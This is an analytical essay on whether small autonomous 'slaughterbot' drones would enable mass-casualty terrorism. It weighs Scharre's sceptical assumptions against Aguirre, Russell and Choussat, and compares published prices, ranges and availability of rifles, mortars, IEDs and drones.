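In his first critique, IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), Scharre agreed that terrorists with swarms of killer drones would be terrible, but he thought the film's polish hid gaps in its logic. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* quotes his list of the four assumptions that the plot depends on:

1. Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
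2. No defence against them works.
3. Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
4. Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these four assumptions ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". The massacres in the film depend on something like all four, so his objection holds if even one is false. But he states some of them in a more extreme form than a serious attack would require. Terrorists could do great harm if a government lost a single large shipment of drones, or if defences stopped only half of an attack.

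Scharre was much less reassuring about small attacks. He wrote that the technology for turning a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon is already too common to stop, and he compared the problem to terrorists driving cars into crowds. So he expects terrorists to get autonomous weapons, but he doubts they will get enough of them, and use them well enough, to kill on the scale the film shows.

### Rifles and lorries

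People who want to kill at random already have the means. One reader of *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology* objected that a rifle or a truck gives a terrorist a much better trade-off between complexity and deaths than $500 drones do. In Nice in 2016, one man with a truck killed 86 people.

The critic who debated Aguirre also argued that other cheap ways to attack a city have existed for years and nobody has used them. If so, a lack of suitable weapons may not be what stops most potential mass killers. That inference is reasonable but limited, because a new weapon could appeal to people whom the old methods did not.

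Drones might also be just another way to deliver a bomb. Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots* reports that some academics see uncrewed systems as only a new way to deliver weapons and sensors that already existed. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) similarly describes the Islamic State's crude armed drones as improvised bombs that came from the air. Other scholars answer that a delivery system can itself change warfare, as Genghis Khan's horsemen, the British navy and intercontinental missiles did. This is a good answer for drones in general but a weaker one for autonomy, since a piloted drone can deliver the same bomb to the same place.

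Choussat conceded in the discussion under the article that terrorists might find drone swarms harder to acquire and use than a truck. He still worried about swarms because they would have great shock value, which terrorists want, and because a fairly small load of them could threaten many more people than any other munition of the same size, short of a nuclear bomb. He thought this threat could make them worth the cost to a weak state as a deterrent. That is a serious concern, but it doesn't bear much on which weapon a terrorist would choose.

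### One victim, one pilot

The critic argued in 2019 that autonomous targeting makes a drone worse for an ordinary murder, since flying it yourself is cheaper, easier and more reliable. This is presumably because one attack needs only one pilot, who can recognise the victim without special software and react to unexpected events. The critic also noted that a drone carrying a firearm had attracted wide publicity in 2015, but knew of no drone murder since. Would-be murderers had shown so little interest in piloted drones that they were unlikely to be waiting for autonomous ones.

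The critic allowed one exception, which is close to Russell's. Some political leaders have jammers, which block the radio link between pilot and drone, so autonomy could already help an assassin. But leaders also have guards, vehicles and bullet-resistant glass, and most assassination attempts fail, as one with drones did in 2018. In the worst case, the critic wrote, politicians could avoid public events and speak to cameras from somewhere safe, which would be unfortunate but wouldn't stop governments from functioning. This seems to understate the harm, because driving elected leaders out of public life with a few cheap weapons would be a large effect. Aguirre counts this kind of reaction by society as part of the harm.

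Would-be assassins have since shown more interest in drones. The World Economic Forum (2022) lists an attempt on the life of Iraq's prime minister among attacks that used either piloted drones or weapons that fly themselves to a set location. Neither kind selects its own target, so the case suggests that assassins want drones but can do without autonomy. One of the sceptical readers in 2026 thought assassination was the only realistic use, and worried about clever, patient engineering students who feel they have little to lose.

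Aguirre replied that autonomous weapons are harder to trace and less dangerous for the attacker to use, and that lower risk has made a large difference to violence before, as in the American drone programme. The critic asked whether there had been any unclaimed drone attacks, and whether autonomy would change that. Terrorist groups usually want the credit, so anonymity is more useful to a government's assassin or someone with a private grudge. The American example also slightly supports the sceptics' case, because people piloted those drones.

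### Who would build them

In 2020 the critic said that three years after the film, nobody seemed to be developing such drones publicly, which suggested to him or her that they were "really not so easy or useful". Aguirre answered that the film was a warning about a possible future. He said that nobody has fought a full-scale nuclear war either, and that risk is still real. He also cited the Kargu, a Turkish attack drone, as a sign that lethal autonomous weapons were fairly easy to develop and that buyers would find them useful.

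Later events have mostly supported Aguirre on this point. *Killer Robots Are Here* covers reports that autonomous quadcopters had been used in action in Libya, though as of 2026 experts knew of no confirmed attack on people by a fully autonomous weapon. Choussat (2026) writes that fist-sized reconnaissance drones are already on the front lines, as are semi-autonomous weapons, such as Russia's V2U, with software that can track a person. Armies and companies are clearly not ignoring the technology. But none of these machines is the weapon in the film, a palm-sized drone mass-produced to kill crowds.

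Scharre's first assumption was also about why governments would want such drones. An army mainly needs weapons that defeat other armies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2020), he said that the laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians, and that building a weapon that cannot be used without breaking this rule would be illegal. He added that some governments and terrorist groups ignore the law, and gave Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, as an example.

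Russell and colleagues had already replied in 2018 that a weapon's original purpose gives little protection, because someone could easily use a drone like the Switchblade against civilians instead of soldiers. They also cited CODE, a Pentagon programme to let groups of drones work with only occasional radio contact. They expected production to rise dramatically once a single operator could launch thousands of drones.

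Drone production did rise dramatically, but the rise didn't depend on autonomy. According to *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and President Zelenskyy then set out to produce a million in 2024. Scharre's first assumption is that governments will mass-produce small lethal drones to create a weapon of mass destruction. Governments clearly will mass-produce small drones, many of them lethal, but the war in Ukraine is no evidence that they will do so for that purpose, because people there pilot most of the drones and aim them at soldiers and equipment.

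The same figures suggest how much industry a massacre would require. Aguirre's example of 100,000 deaths uses 200,000 drones. That is a fifth of Ukraine's target for 2024, or as many as the country would lose in twenty months at the 2023 rate. Ukraine had foreign money and a national government, and it did not have to hide from the police. The critic thought a non-state group could not place an order for hundreds of thousands of autonomous killing machines.

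Aguirre did not dispute this, and in the same exchange he named smaller states as the main danger for the largest attacks. That settles much of the dispute about terrorists, but it leaves open how much autonomous drones would add to what small states can already do. A small state with artillery or bombers can already kill thousands within range. The drones would add most if such a state wanted to threaten a distant or much stronger enemy, as Choussat fears.

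### From armies to terrorists

The critic also doubted that a group unable to build thousands of drones could get them from someone else, and called it unrealistic to think that a military would build drones for mass murder and then lose them to terrorists. Military software doesn't seem to spread this way. Syrian insurgents did not use the US Army's battle command software, for example, and the critic saw no pirated use of foreign military software in general. Targeting software would probably also depend on special military hardware.

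The comparison with command software is not very convincing. Command software helps an army with a large network of units and radios, so insurgents would have little use for a copy. But a program that recognises people from the air would be useful to a group with only ten drones.

The critic then argued that terrorists could adapt civilian technology for the same purpose, so keeping autonomous weapons from armies would do little to stop them. This conflicts with the previous argument, because the secrecy of military software protects nobody if civilian software is good enough. The two arguments are consistent only as a claim about policy, that whether armies adopt autonomous weapons has little effect on terrorism.

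Russell accepts a good deal of this. He wrote in 2022 that commercial drones could already lock onto particular people, and that once anyone adapts such software for killing, there is no practical way to stop the code from spreading. He saw limiting the spread of the aircraft as the only plausible countermeasure. So neither he nor the critic expects secrecy about software to keep terrorists from building autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether suitable drones will be available in large numbers.

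Aguirre argued that autonomous weapons could spread because arms manufacturers export what they make, and weapons that one state buys can later reach someone else. China and Turkey were selling drones to countries in conflict-prone regions. He mentioned weapons that had passed from Syria to Hezbollah, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure the former Soviet Union's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In 2026 Choussat added the example of the Shahed drone, which was expensive to develop but became cheap enough that the Houthis now launch it from Yemen.

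These cases count against Scharre's third assumption as he worded it, though not all of them show that governments can't control their weapons. Iran, for example, arms the Houthis on purpose. A sponsor might be more careful with a weapon that could kill thousands of civilians, since the victims' government would probably blame both the sponsor and the group. A reader also told Choussat that groups that control territory, such as Hezbollah and the Houthis, have to fear retaliation themselves. Choussat replied that small, mobile cells could survive it. But such cells are the least able to develop the weapon, and a sponsor has the least control over what they do with it.

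### Organising a large attack

In his February 2018 reply to Russell and colleagues, Scharre thought it unlikely that non-state groups would use drones on a scale that made "weapons of mass destruction" a reasonable description. Armed groups had just carried out several attacks with more than one drone. Someone had sent 13 home-made drones against a Russian air base in Syria, and attackers in the Red Sea had used three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker. Scharre predicted more such attacks, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, and eventually with drones that cooperate as a swarm.

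The prediction of larger attacks came true quickly. In September 2019, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles got past Saudi Arabia's air defences and hit two oil sites, halving the country's output, according to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*. The Houthis claimed responsibility, though the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran. The drones were probably not fully autonomous and did not communicate with each other to pick targets. If the Houthis did carry out the attack, a non-state group can coordinate a sophisticated operation without the technology that is supposed to make such operations possible.

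Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 is an even clearer counterexample to Scharre's fourth assumption. Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in a coordinated assault, mostly with ordinary weapons. The assault took several thousand attackers, which fits Aguirre's view that deaths from guns rise with the number of people using them. But Hamas governed a territory and had years to prepare, so the attack is weak evidence of what a cell of ten people could organise.

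Even if its drones needed no pilots, such a cell would still have to obtain, test, store and move its weapons before an attack. Autonomy reduces this work much less than it reduces the work of piloting. Readers of Choussat's article raised several versions of this objection. They wrote that terrorist groups have few first-rate engineers and that a complicated weapon needs repeated testing, which is hard to do in secret. One added that intelligence services are good at catching domestic groups, especially when the members have to coordinate.

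Choussat's main reply was that terrorists would not have to do the engineering. Once several major militaries have standardised and mass-produced autonomous drones, groups could smuggle them or get them from a sponsor, as they do with other munitions. This would spare them most of the development and much of the testing, but they would still have to store and transport the drones, and a very large shipment would give the police more chances to notice something.

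If the sceptics are right about organisation, militants' progress with these weapons should be gradual. Modern War Institute's *The Militant Drone Threat Is No Longer New* predicts that most innovations by militants will be small, though some could have outsized effects. It compares them to improvised bombs in Iraq, which started out crude and improved as opposing forces got better at finding them. Those bombs killed a great many people without any single leap in technology, so the comparison is not entirely reassuring.

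Scharre has continued to warn about the smaller threat. In a 2021 article excerpted by CNAS (2021), he said that the spread of drones "levels the playing field" between the United States and terrorist or rebel groups. O'Brien (2021), in *AI battleships and killer drones*, reports his warning that someone could soon build a simple autonomous weapon. Both statements are consistent with his 2018 view that terrorists would get crude weapons in modest numbers.

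### Range, time and defences

The critic also argued that the physical limits of small drones restrict how many people they can kill. Cheap ones don't fly far or fast, and their batteries soon run down. An attack could cover only a limited area and would be slow enough for an alarm to spread. Anyone outdoors could then take shelter until the drones ran out of power. Better drones would ease these limits but cost more.

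Aguirre called this analysis highly speculative. He said it assumed that the weapons would improve little, while defenders would be willing and able to protect every "soft" target, meaning a place with no special security. He added that it considered only drones, though other autonomous weapons are possible, and that even if the defences worked, society would have to pay for them and live with the fear. The critic answered that drones would not be so destructive even if nobody prepared for them, and that anyone who imagines better weapons should imagine better defences too. The second point is fair, but weapons and defences need not improve at the same speed.

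Ukraine weakened the argument about short range in 2025, when it struck air bases deep inside Russia with small drones. Schneier, in *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack*, quotes a warning that armies which relied on electrified fences and guard posts will now have to reckon with cheap drones. But a national intelligence service carried out the operation after more than a year of planning, which supports the sceptics' point about organisation.

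Scharre was scornful of the film's second assumption, that no defence works. He wrote in 2017 that the US government was already developing ways to shoot down, jam, hack or catch small drones, and that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the ones in the film. But a defence that works in one place does not protect a whole city. The Atlantic Council says that drones are simple to make and launch, while countermeasures are difficult to develop. Weaver, a computer security researcher, calls defence a hard research problem that governments have to start on before the need arises, partly because police can't scatter secret military systems across cities.

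Evidence from the war supports both sides. Choussat writes that 75% of the drones now manufactured never reach their targets, but that drones have been strategically decisive. In Aguirre's calculation, a success rate of 25% instead of 50% would double the cost per death from $400 to $800, and killing 100,000 people would take 400,000 drones. That assumes every drone that arrives kills someone. The lower success rate might be an inconvenience for a rich state, but it would be a much bigger problem for a terrorist group, which would have to obtain and hide twice as many weapons. However, the success rate could be higher in an unprepared city.

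### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Whether autonomous weapons make a single killing easier depends on how much skill and courage a piloted attack requires and how many people lack them, while for a massacre it depends on production, supply, secrecy and defence. Some of this will become clear as armies decide what to buy. Other facts, such as the share of drones that would reach their victims in an ordinary city, are hard to learn without an attack.

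| Question | What sceptics expect | What the other side expects |
|---|---|---|
| Can most would-be killers manage with a piloted drone? | Yes, and it is cheaper and more reliable | Many lack the skill or fear that someone will trace them |
| Does the lack of a suitable weapon hold many people back? | Rarely, since simple ways to kill already exist | Yes, above all people who would kill but won't risk death or prison |
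| Will states mass-produce small drones that choose human targets? | Not as weapons for killing civilians | Yes, and others can turn them on civilians |
| Will terrorists obtain thousands of them? | Probably not | Yes, through exports, sponsors or the black market |
| Can a small group prepare a very large attack in secret? | Probably not, because preparation still takes many people | More easily than before, because the attack needs no pilots |
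| How many drones would reach their victims in an unprepared city? | Few, and fewer as the alarm spreads | Enough to make mass killing cheap |

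## Cost and availability of guns, mortars, bombs and drones

The claim that small killer drones could cost less than AK-47s is one of the few in this dispute that can be checked against published prices. Figures for rifles, mortars, homemade bombs and drones are available from researchers, armies and journalists, but they aren't directly comparable. Some are what a government paid a manufacturer, others are what a dealer asked in an illegal market, and several are more than ten years old. They can show whether a weapon costs hundreds of dollars or tens of thousands, but they are too rough to show a $50 difference between two weapons.

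### Firearms

The Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, estimates in *Global Firearms Holdings* that civilians owned about 857 million of the world's roughly one billion firearms in 2017, up from 650 million in 2006. Americans owned 393 million of them, or 121 for every 100 residents, compared with 53 in Yemen, 39 in Serbia, 35 in Canada and less than one in Japan. The centre also found that Americans had been acquiring around 14 million more each year. Reported legal exports of small arms rose from $5 billion in 2019 to $9.2 billion in 2024, according to the centre's *Global update*.

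A new rifle or pistol in an American shop usually costs between a few hundred dollars and a little over a thousand. Many buyers with a clean record can take one home the same day. Many would-be attackers already own a gun or live with someone who does, so they pay nothing.

In Europe, illegal guns can be cheap, but most people don't know anyone who sells them. *Illicit weapons in the Western Balkans*, by the organised crime research network GI-TOC, puts the price of an automatic rifle there at around €200 to €400. Terrorists often use criminal connections to get guns from the illegal market, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2022). Nils Duquet of the Flemish Peace Institute told The Brussels Times (*Study reveals terrorists have easier access to weapons than before*) that criminals with good connections can get even heavy weapons. A petty criminal may therefore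 find a rifle more easily than a much richer engineer with no criminal record.

These obstacles have not made guns rare in European terrorism. ICCT (2024), a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, finds that many right-wing extremists in Western Europe now prefer firearms, and that firearm attacks are the deadliest on average. In 2011, a gunman killed 69 people on the Norwegian island of Utøya.

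Prices in and around war zones vary much more. The Small Arms Survey's *Price Watch* (2013) tracked illegal markets in three countries from February 2011 to September 2012. An AK-47 or its close relative, the AKM, cost $1,606 on average in Lebanon, $1,205 in Pakistan and $731 in Somalia. Pakistani workshops made copies that sold for $148. Cartridges cost about a dollar or less each.

*Price Watch* also summarises a 2007 study by Killicoat of why Kalashnikov prices differ between countries. Effective regulation raises prices, while porous borders and weapons left over from a recent war lower them. Price is therefore partly a measure of access, because dealers charge more for guns that are hard to get. Killicoat also found that cheaper rifles are associated with a higher risk of civil war, independently of other risk factors. This is some of the best evidence that the price of a weapon can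 affect the amount of violence, although it concerns groups arming hundreds or thousands of people rather than an assassin who needs only one gun.

### Mortars

Published black-market prices for mortars are scarce. The best figures come from US spending to arm the former Afghan government. *Open Markets* (Blancafort, LeBrun and Varisco, 2025) reproduces Pentagon data for 2005 to 2021 that include 1,845 mortars worth $41.6 million, or about $22,500 each. Shells ranged from about $110 for the common medium size to about $650 for the heaviest. Rifles in the same data averaged about $580, so one mortar cost nearly as much as 39 rifles.

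Those are the prices governments pay. An armed group usually captures mortars or gets them from a sponsoring state, and then the price matters very little. When the Afghan government collapsed in August 2021, the Taliban took over most of its arsenal. The Pentagon estimated that about 316,000 of the 427,000 small arms and light weapons it had supplied were still in the country.

What happened next is a useful test of the fear that states will lose autonomous weapons to terrorists. Blancafort and colleagues monitored markets in Afghanistan and across the Pakistani border for almost two years. They describe trafficking as more of a "slow drip" than a flood, and found no sign of catastrophic losses from Taliban stocks. But they think supplies to al-Qaeda, the Pakistani Taliban and other militant groups are probably significant. Some of these supplies appear to be deliberate gifts from the Taliban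 to old allies, which better security at the arsenals would not stop.

The Taliban takeover affected old and new weapons differently. In late 2022, the average price of a Kalashnikov in the Afghan provinces studied was $525, which local sources called the lowest in two decades. The researchers reported that American M4 and M16 rifles cost two to three times as much, and the Taliban reportedly controlled them especially carefully. If an army with autonomous drones collapsed, whoever took over would probably guard the drones as carefully, at least until they had plenty. The drones would eventually reach the black market, but perhaps years later and at a high price.

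### Homemade bombs

IEDs are cheap and widespread. *We Could Take a Lesson From Islamist Militants*, from the Institute for Policy Studies, quotes a Pentagon estimate, first reported by Wired, that the average cost of the cheaper kinds fell from $1,125 in 2006 to $265 in 2009. *The evolution of the IED*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports an average of 608 IED attacks a month across 99 countries outside Iraq and Afghanistan in the first nine months of 2011. Price therefore rarely stops people from using bombs, and organised groups in much of the world have overcome whatever other obstacles there are.

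The explosive is the hard part for most other people. Governments try to control precursors, the chemicals used to make explosives, but many of these have ordinary uses in farming, industry or the home. Lieutenant General Michael Oates, who led the American military's effort against IEDs, said that precursors are "not just a military problem" (Pellerin (2010), in *IED Eradication Needs Global Attention, General Says*). The European Union has gone further than most governments. Since 2021 it has barred members of the public from buying the most dangerous precursors above set strengths without a licence, and it requires shops to report suspicious purchases. The United States has traditionally relied more on sellers to cooperate voluntarily.

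Such rules make a bomb slower and riskier to prepare, even if the materials stay cheap. Buyers have to explain their purchase to the shop, and a suspicious order can lead to a police visit before any weapon exists. An experienced group with smugglers can get around the rules much more easily than a beginner.

There is a little evidence that scarcity makes a difference even in a war. Defence IQ's *Number of IED attacks down 30% as price of raw materials soar* quotes Lieutenant General Adrian Bradshaw, then deputy commander of the international force in Afghanistan, as saying that explosive materials had become much more expensive over twelve months. A bomb that had cost insurgents $200 now cost at least $600, he said. The price rise may not explain the whole drop in attacks, since the fighting changed in other ways too. But an extra $400 per bomb is a small sum for an insurgency, so if the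 price did matter, it was probably because it reflected a real shortage.

### Drones and guidance modules

Consumer drones with cameras sell for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, and ordinary people can buy them in most countries. Kreps (2021) writes in *Democratizing Harm* that the Islamic State was using small $650 quadcopters in Mosul, where an American armed drone would have cost $22,000. The drones that interest drug cartels can carry much heavier loads and cost about $5,000.

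Kreps uses these figures to argue that AI is lowering the barriers for non-state groups. She points out that AI technologies need less capital than missiles and that anyone can adapt some of the algorithms for free. She may well be right about the software, but the Islamic State saved money because a large civilian market had made camera drones cheap.

FPV drones have become a standard industrial product in Ukraine. Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones really cost* estimates that one costs around $400, and Chiu (2026), in *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*, gives the same price for a drone that destroyed a helicopter. vctr.media's *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (2026) gives a wide range for one common size, from 10,000 to 35,000 hryvnias (roughly $220 to $780), depending on its equipment.

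Terminal guidance adds little to the price of a drone. RBC-Ukraine reports that one module costs $50 to $100 and says this is less than 10% of the price of a typical FPV drone. Even $50 is 12.5% of the price of a $400 drone, so the modules presumably go on more expensive drones, or the percentage is slightly too low. Defence Matters gives the price of a complete drone with guidance as 18,500 hryvnias (about $410) and puts the increase at roughly 10%, which would make the guidance worth about $40. Even a $100 module, the most expensive of these, would add only a quarter to the price of a $400 drone.

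These are wartime prices for an army, and the drones go to the army, so a terrorist in Hamburg can't order them. OSW (2025), a Polish think tank, gives a figure of about 2.2 million drones of all types for Ukraine in 2024. Even so, a single brigade was using only several hundred FPV drones a month when it needed about 2,500. According to Janes (2026), the German government paid for another 50,000 drones with terminal guidance, which manufacturers began delivering in July 2026.

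None of these prices is for an autonomous weapon, and there is no established market price for a drone that reliably chooses its own targets. The extra hardware might be cheap, but the software also has to be written and tested, and that cost is spread across all the drones that use it. A hypothetical development cost of $500,000 would add $5,000 to each of 100 drones but only $5 to each of 100,000. Mass production therefore reduces the cost per drone more for autonomous drones than for piloted ones. A small group could avoid most of the development cost by adapting free software, but its weapon would be less reliable.

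RUSI's *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* argues that non-state groups can already get the hardware, software and expertise for a minimal homemade autonomous weapon if they see some benefit in it, though such weapons are often fragile. Finished military systems are spreading to anyone with enough money, including non-state groups, but only the wealthiest states can afford the most sophisticated ones. In many areas advanced conventional weapons are still better, so buyers have less reason to switch.

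### The prices side by side

The table brings these figures together. Where a dollar price comes from dividing a total or converting a currency, it is rounded.

| Weapon | Published price | Country and year | What limits access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalashnikov, illegal market | $525 on average | Afghanistan, 2022 | Finding a dealer; local commanders |
| Kalashnikov, illegal market | $731 / $1,205 / $1,606 on average | Somalia / Pakistan / Lebanon, 2011–12 | Finding a dealer; nearby wars push prices up |
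| Local copy of a Kalashnikov | $148 | Pakistan, 2011–12 | Workshops exist in few places |
| Automatic rifle, illegal market | €200–400 | Western Balkans, undated | Criminal contacts |
| Mortar | $22,500, plus $110–650 per shell | US supplies to Afghanistan, 2005–21 | Armies, capture or a state sponsor |
| IED, cheaper kinds | $265 on average | Pentagon estimate, 2009 | Explosives and the skill to use them |
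| IED | $600 or more | Afghanistan, undated | The same, with scarcer materials |
| Small consumer drone, unarmed | $650 | Iraq, about 2017 | Little for the aircraft; explosives to arm it |
| FPV drone | $220–780, often about $400 | Ukraine, 2025–26 | Military supply; explosives |
| Terminal guidance | $40–100 extra | Ukraine, about 2025 | Military supply; technical skill |
| Drone that chooses its own targets | No established price | – | Working software; explosives |

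It is not always clear whether the drone prices include a warhead. Mortar shells and IEDs already contain explosives, so the table makes drones look a little cheaper than they would be in an attack.

### Is a drone cheaper than an AK-47?

On purchase price alone, the 2018 forecast by Russell and colleagues has held up well, at least for drones that people pilot. A $400 FPV drone costs less than the average Kalashnikov did in Afghanistan in 2022, and about a quarter of the average in Lebanon in 2012. Terminal guidance would raise the drone's price to between $410 and $500, still below both averages. But a Balkan rifle costs about the same as the drone or less, and a Pakistani copy costs much less. In 2024 Blancafort and colleagues found Kalashnikovs priced from $218 to $1,386 in a single Afghan province, so whether the drone is cheaper can depend on which dealer the buyer knows.

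The comparison also slightly favours drones, because it uses an army's bulk price for drones and a smuggler's price for single guns. A smuggled military drone would carry a similar mark-up. The forecast also wasn't about the FPV drones of 2026, which are larger than the palm-sized machines in *Slaughterbots* and need a pilot. Aguirre predicted a near-future price of $100. The critic who debated him wrote in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* that drones at that price could fly only about 100 metres.

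The bigger difference is that an attack drone usually works only once, while a rifle lasts for decades. An insurgent who buys a $700 rifle and uses it in fifty fights, firing $30 worth of ammunition each time, would spend $2,200. Using a $400 drone in each fight would cost $20,000. A terrorist who expects to die or go to prison after one attack doesn't benefit from the rifle's long life, and would spend several hundred dollars on either weapon.

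Russell and colleagues' claim that drones would also be cheaper to use is better supported, since over a long war people cost far more than rifles. But replacing pilots with autonomy saves little per drone, because one pilot can fly many drones. If a group pays a pilot $600 a month and the pilot flies sixty drones a month, the wages come to $10 per drone, which is less than even the cheapest guidance module costs. Autonomy would save money if it also replaced the people who carry, prepare and launch the drones, but these prices are not evidence that it does. It would still help a group with too few pilots.

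So the AK-47 claim is false as a description of what an ordinary attacker can buy today. It is roughly true of the price a factory could charge for a small drone, and may one day be true of an autonomous one.

### What an attack costs

Weapons are often a small part of what attackers spend. *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, a report by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), estimates that three quarters of the plots it studied in Western Europe cost less than $10,000. Only one in four cells received money from an international terrorist organisation, and a growing share funded themselves through legal activities such as work. Getting a $700 rifle for free would cut the cost of a $10,000 plot by 7%.

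Even these low figures usually omit some costs. The UN estimated that the 2004 Madrid train bombings cost about $10,000, but the Washington Institute notes that this seems to exclude living costs and training for more than twenty people. It quotes Stuart Levey, a US Treasury official, as saying that the cost of financing terrorism "cannot be measured by the cost of a primitive destructive act". Estimates for Palestinian attacks ranged from $150 to $50,000, probably because they counted different costs as well as covering different attacks.

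Failures also count, and they can be expensive. If everything that goes into an attempt costs the same each time, then:

cost per successful attack = (weapons + people + preparation) ÷ success rate

Suppose a group spends $500 on a guided drone and $4,500 on everything else for each attempt, and half of its attempts succeed. Each success costs $10,000. Halving the price of the drone would reduce that to $9,500, while raising the success rate from 50% to 60% would reduce it to about $8,300. For this group, whether the drone works matters much more than its price. Militarnyi's *Cheap Is Not a Strategy* (2026) criticizes makers and buyers of military drones for focusing on how cheap a drone can be, and argues that the cheapest drone rarely gives the cheapest result. Ukraine puts the cost of taking a Russian soldier out of action at about $918, more than the price of two $400 drones.

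Terrorists killed people cheaply long before drones were available. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $500,000, according to Levitt (2017), and killed nearly 3,000 people, or about $170 per death, less than half of Aguirre's $400. They were still hard to carry out, because they took years of planning and nineteen men willing to die. Levitt contrasts them with attacks by lone offenders and small groups, who need very little money or preparation. Money does not seem to hold back most attackers at either end of this range. If so, cheaper weapons would add few attacks by individuals, though they could still matter to an insurgency that has to arm thousands of people.

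### Most armed drones need an explosive

A drone bought in a shop carries a camera but no weapon. To kill someone with it, most attackers would have to add an explosive, so they face the main obstacle to making an IED, which is getting explosives and handling them safely. Software that finds and follows a victim does not remove this obstacle.

Explosives can be hard to get even where guns are not. In the Western Balkans, according to GI-TOC, a kilogram of military plastic explosive costs several times as much as an automatic rifle. In such places, drones that carry explosives are at a disadvantage to guns, and better artificial intelligence will not change that.

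Insurgents in a country full of abandoned or captured munitions have little trouble finding explosives, which is one reason IEDs are so common there. A drone that gets close to its victim may also need less explosive than a roadside bomb, so getting explosives could be slightly less of an obstacle for drone attacks. Some drones can carry a gun instead, though this has been much less common.

Finished weapons are a more serious exception. A military attack drone can come with its warhead, so whoever steals, captures or receives one needs no precursors and no bomb-maker. Controls on precursors help against someone who converts a consumer drone, but not against someone who has factory-made munitions. This is a good reason to treat mass production by states as a separate danger from home-made drones. However, the advantage comes from the ready-made warhead, so a piloted military drone offers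 it too.

### Who would find a drone cheaper or easier

For a lone attacker in the United States, a gun is the easier choice in nearly every case. It costs about as much as an FPV drone and needs no explosive, and the country has more guns than people. An attacker could still prefer a drone for killing from far away or reaching a protected target, rather than for its price or availability.

In Western Europe, whether a drone is an easier weapon to use than a gun depends on whom the attacker knows. Someone with friends in organised crime can probably get a gun and will probably prefer it. Someone without those contacts can easily buy a drone but will have difficulty buying a rifle. The drone therefore looks attractive, but it still has to be armed, and EU rules on explosive precursors make that harder. The person may well use a knife or a car instead. The same is true in Japan, where guns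 are even rarer. The man who killed former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 made his own gun.

Armed groups in war zones have the most to gain. They often have explosives already, they attack again and again, and they can spread the cost of learning over many drones. For them a drone competes less with the rifle, which every fighter still needs, than with the mortar. At the prices in the table, a mortar and its cheapest shells cost more than $400 drones until the group has fired about 77 times:

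$22,500 ÷ ($400 − $110) ≈ 77.6

This comparison leaves out any separate cost of arming the drones. It also treats one shell as equal to one drone, although a mortar usually needs several shells to hit something small. A group that has captured a mortar is better off keeping it, while one that has neither a mortar nor a sponsor can get a similar ability from drones at a fraction of the price. Piloted drones have therefore greatly expanded what poor insurgencies can afford, and adding terminal guidance makes each shot slightly more expensive.

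These prices matter least to groups with a state sponsor, because they use what the sponsor sends. Their supply depends on how many weapons the sponsor produces and how willing it is to share them.

### Data that would settle the question

Researchers already have methods for collecting most of the missing data. GI-TOC's *Measuring the scope and scale of illicit arms trafficking* (2025) covers seizures, tracing, illegal prices, surveys and studies of how traffickers work. For price data, the IMF's *Eurostat*, a guide to estimating the arms trade in national accounts, points to interior ministries, police records and investigative reports. Few such sources yet record piloted drones separately from those with terminal guidance, let alone from those that can choose a target.

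Police could record, for every drone they seize from a suspected attacker, what guidance software it had and whether they also found an explosive. If they kept finding drones without explosives, and plots that had stalled because the attackers couldn't get explosives, that would mean explosives were the bottleneck, partly because of the rules on precursor chemicals. A rise in factory-made drones with warheads would mean that attackers were getting around that bottleneck. The number of drones seized would be less informative, because it also rises when police search for them more.

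The most useful price would be that of a complete, armed autonomous drone in a market that also sells Kalashnikovs, tracked over several years as the Small Arms Survey tracked rifle prices. If the drone became cheaper than a rifle, the AK-47 claim would be true for the people it warns about. Researchers would also need the price of an armed piloted drone in the same market. If both drone prices fell together, cheap aircraft and diverted munitions would explain the change better than autonomy.

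## Range, training and danger to the attacker

A rifle and an FPV drone both cost a few hundred dollars, but a gunman has to be within sight of the victims, while a drone pilot can sit in a flat several kilometres away. Autonomy saves an individual attacker hardly any money, so if it makes killing easier, it must do so by reducing the skill, number of people or danger involved.

The table's ranges for guns and mortars are rounded from figures that armies and manufacturers publish. The drone ranges are less exact, because they depend on the battery, the load and the weather. Most of the training times come from armies, which teach far more than a single attack requires.

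| Weapon | Typical range | People needed | Training | Accuracy against a chosen target | Must the attacker be near? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearm | Pistol: tens of metres; military rifle: 300–600 m | 1 | Little for close range; weeks in an army | High up close, lower with distance | Yes, within sight |
| Mortar | Factory-made: about 3.5–7 km; home-made: often a few hundred metres | 2–5 | Months in an army | Good enough for a base, poor for one room or person | No, but within range of the shells |
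| IED | None; somebody has to deliver it | 1 to a dozen or more | Little to place one, a lot to make one | High if the victim comes to it | Yes to deliver it, not always when it explodes |
| Piloted drone | FPV: about 5–20 km | 1–4 for one drone | 2–6 weeks in Ukraine | High, even against a moving target, while the link holds | No |
| Autonomous drone | About the same as with a pilot | 1 in principle; 3 with one Ukrainian swarm system | No established figure | Largely unknown | No, and the attacker can leave before the strike |

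Hitting a person several hundred metres away is much harder than shooting someone across a room, so attackers with rifles tend to get far closer than the weapon's range requires.

The US Army trains an infantry mortar soldier for 22 weeks, including basic training. Insurgents can use mortars with less training if they accept more misses.

The number of people involved in an attack varies more for IEDs than for any other weapon in the table, from one man with a parcel to a network that buys, builds, scouts and delivers.

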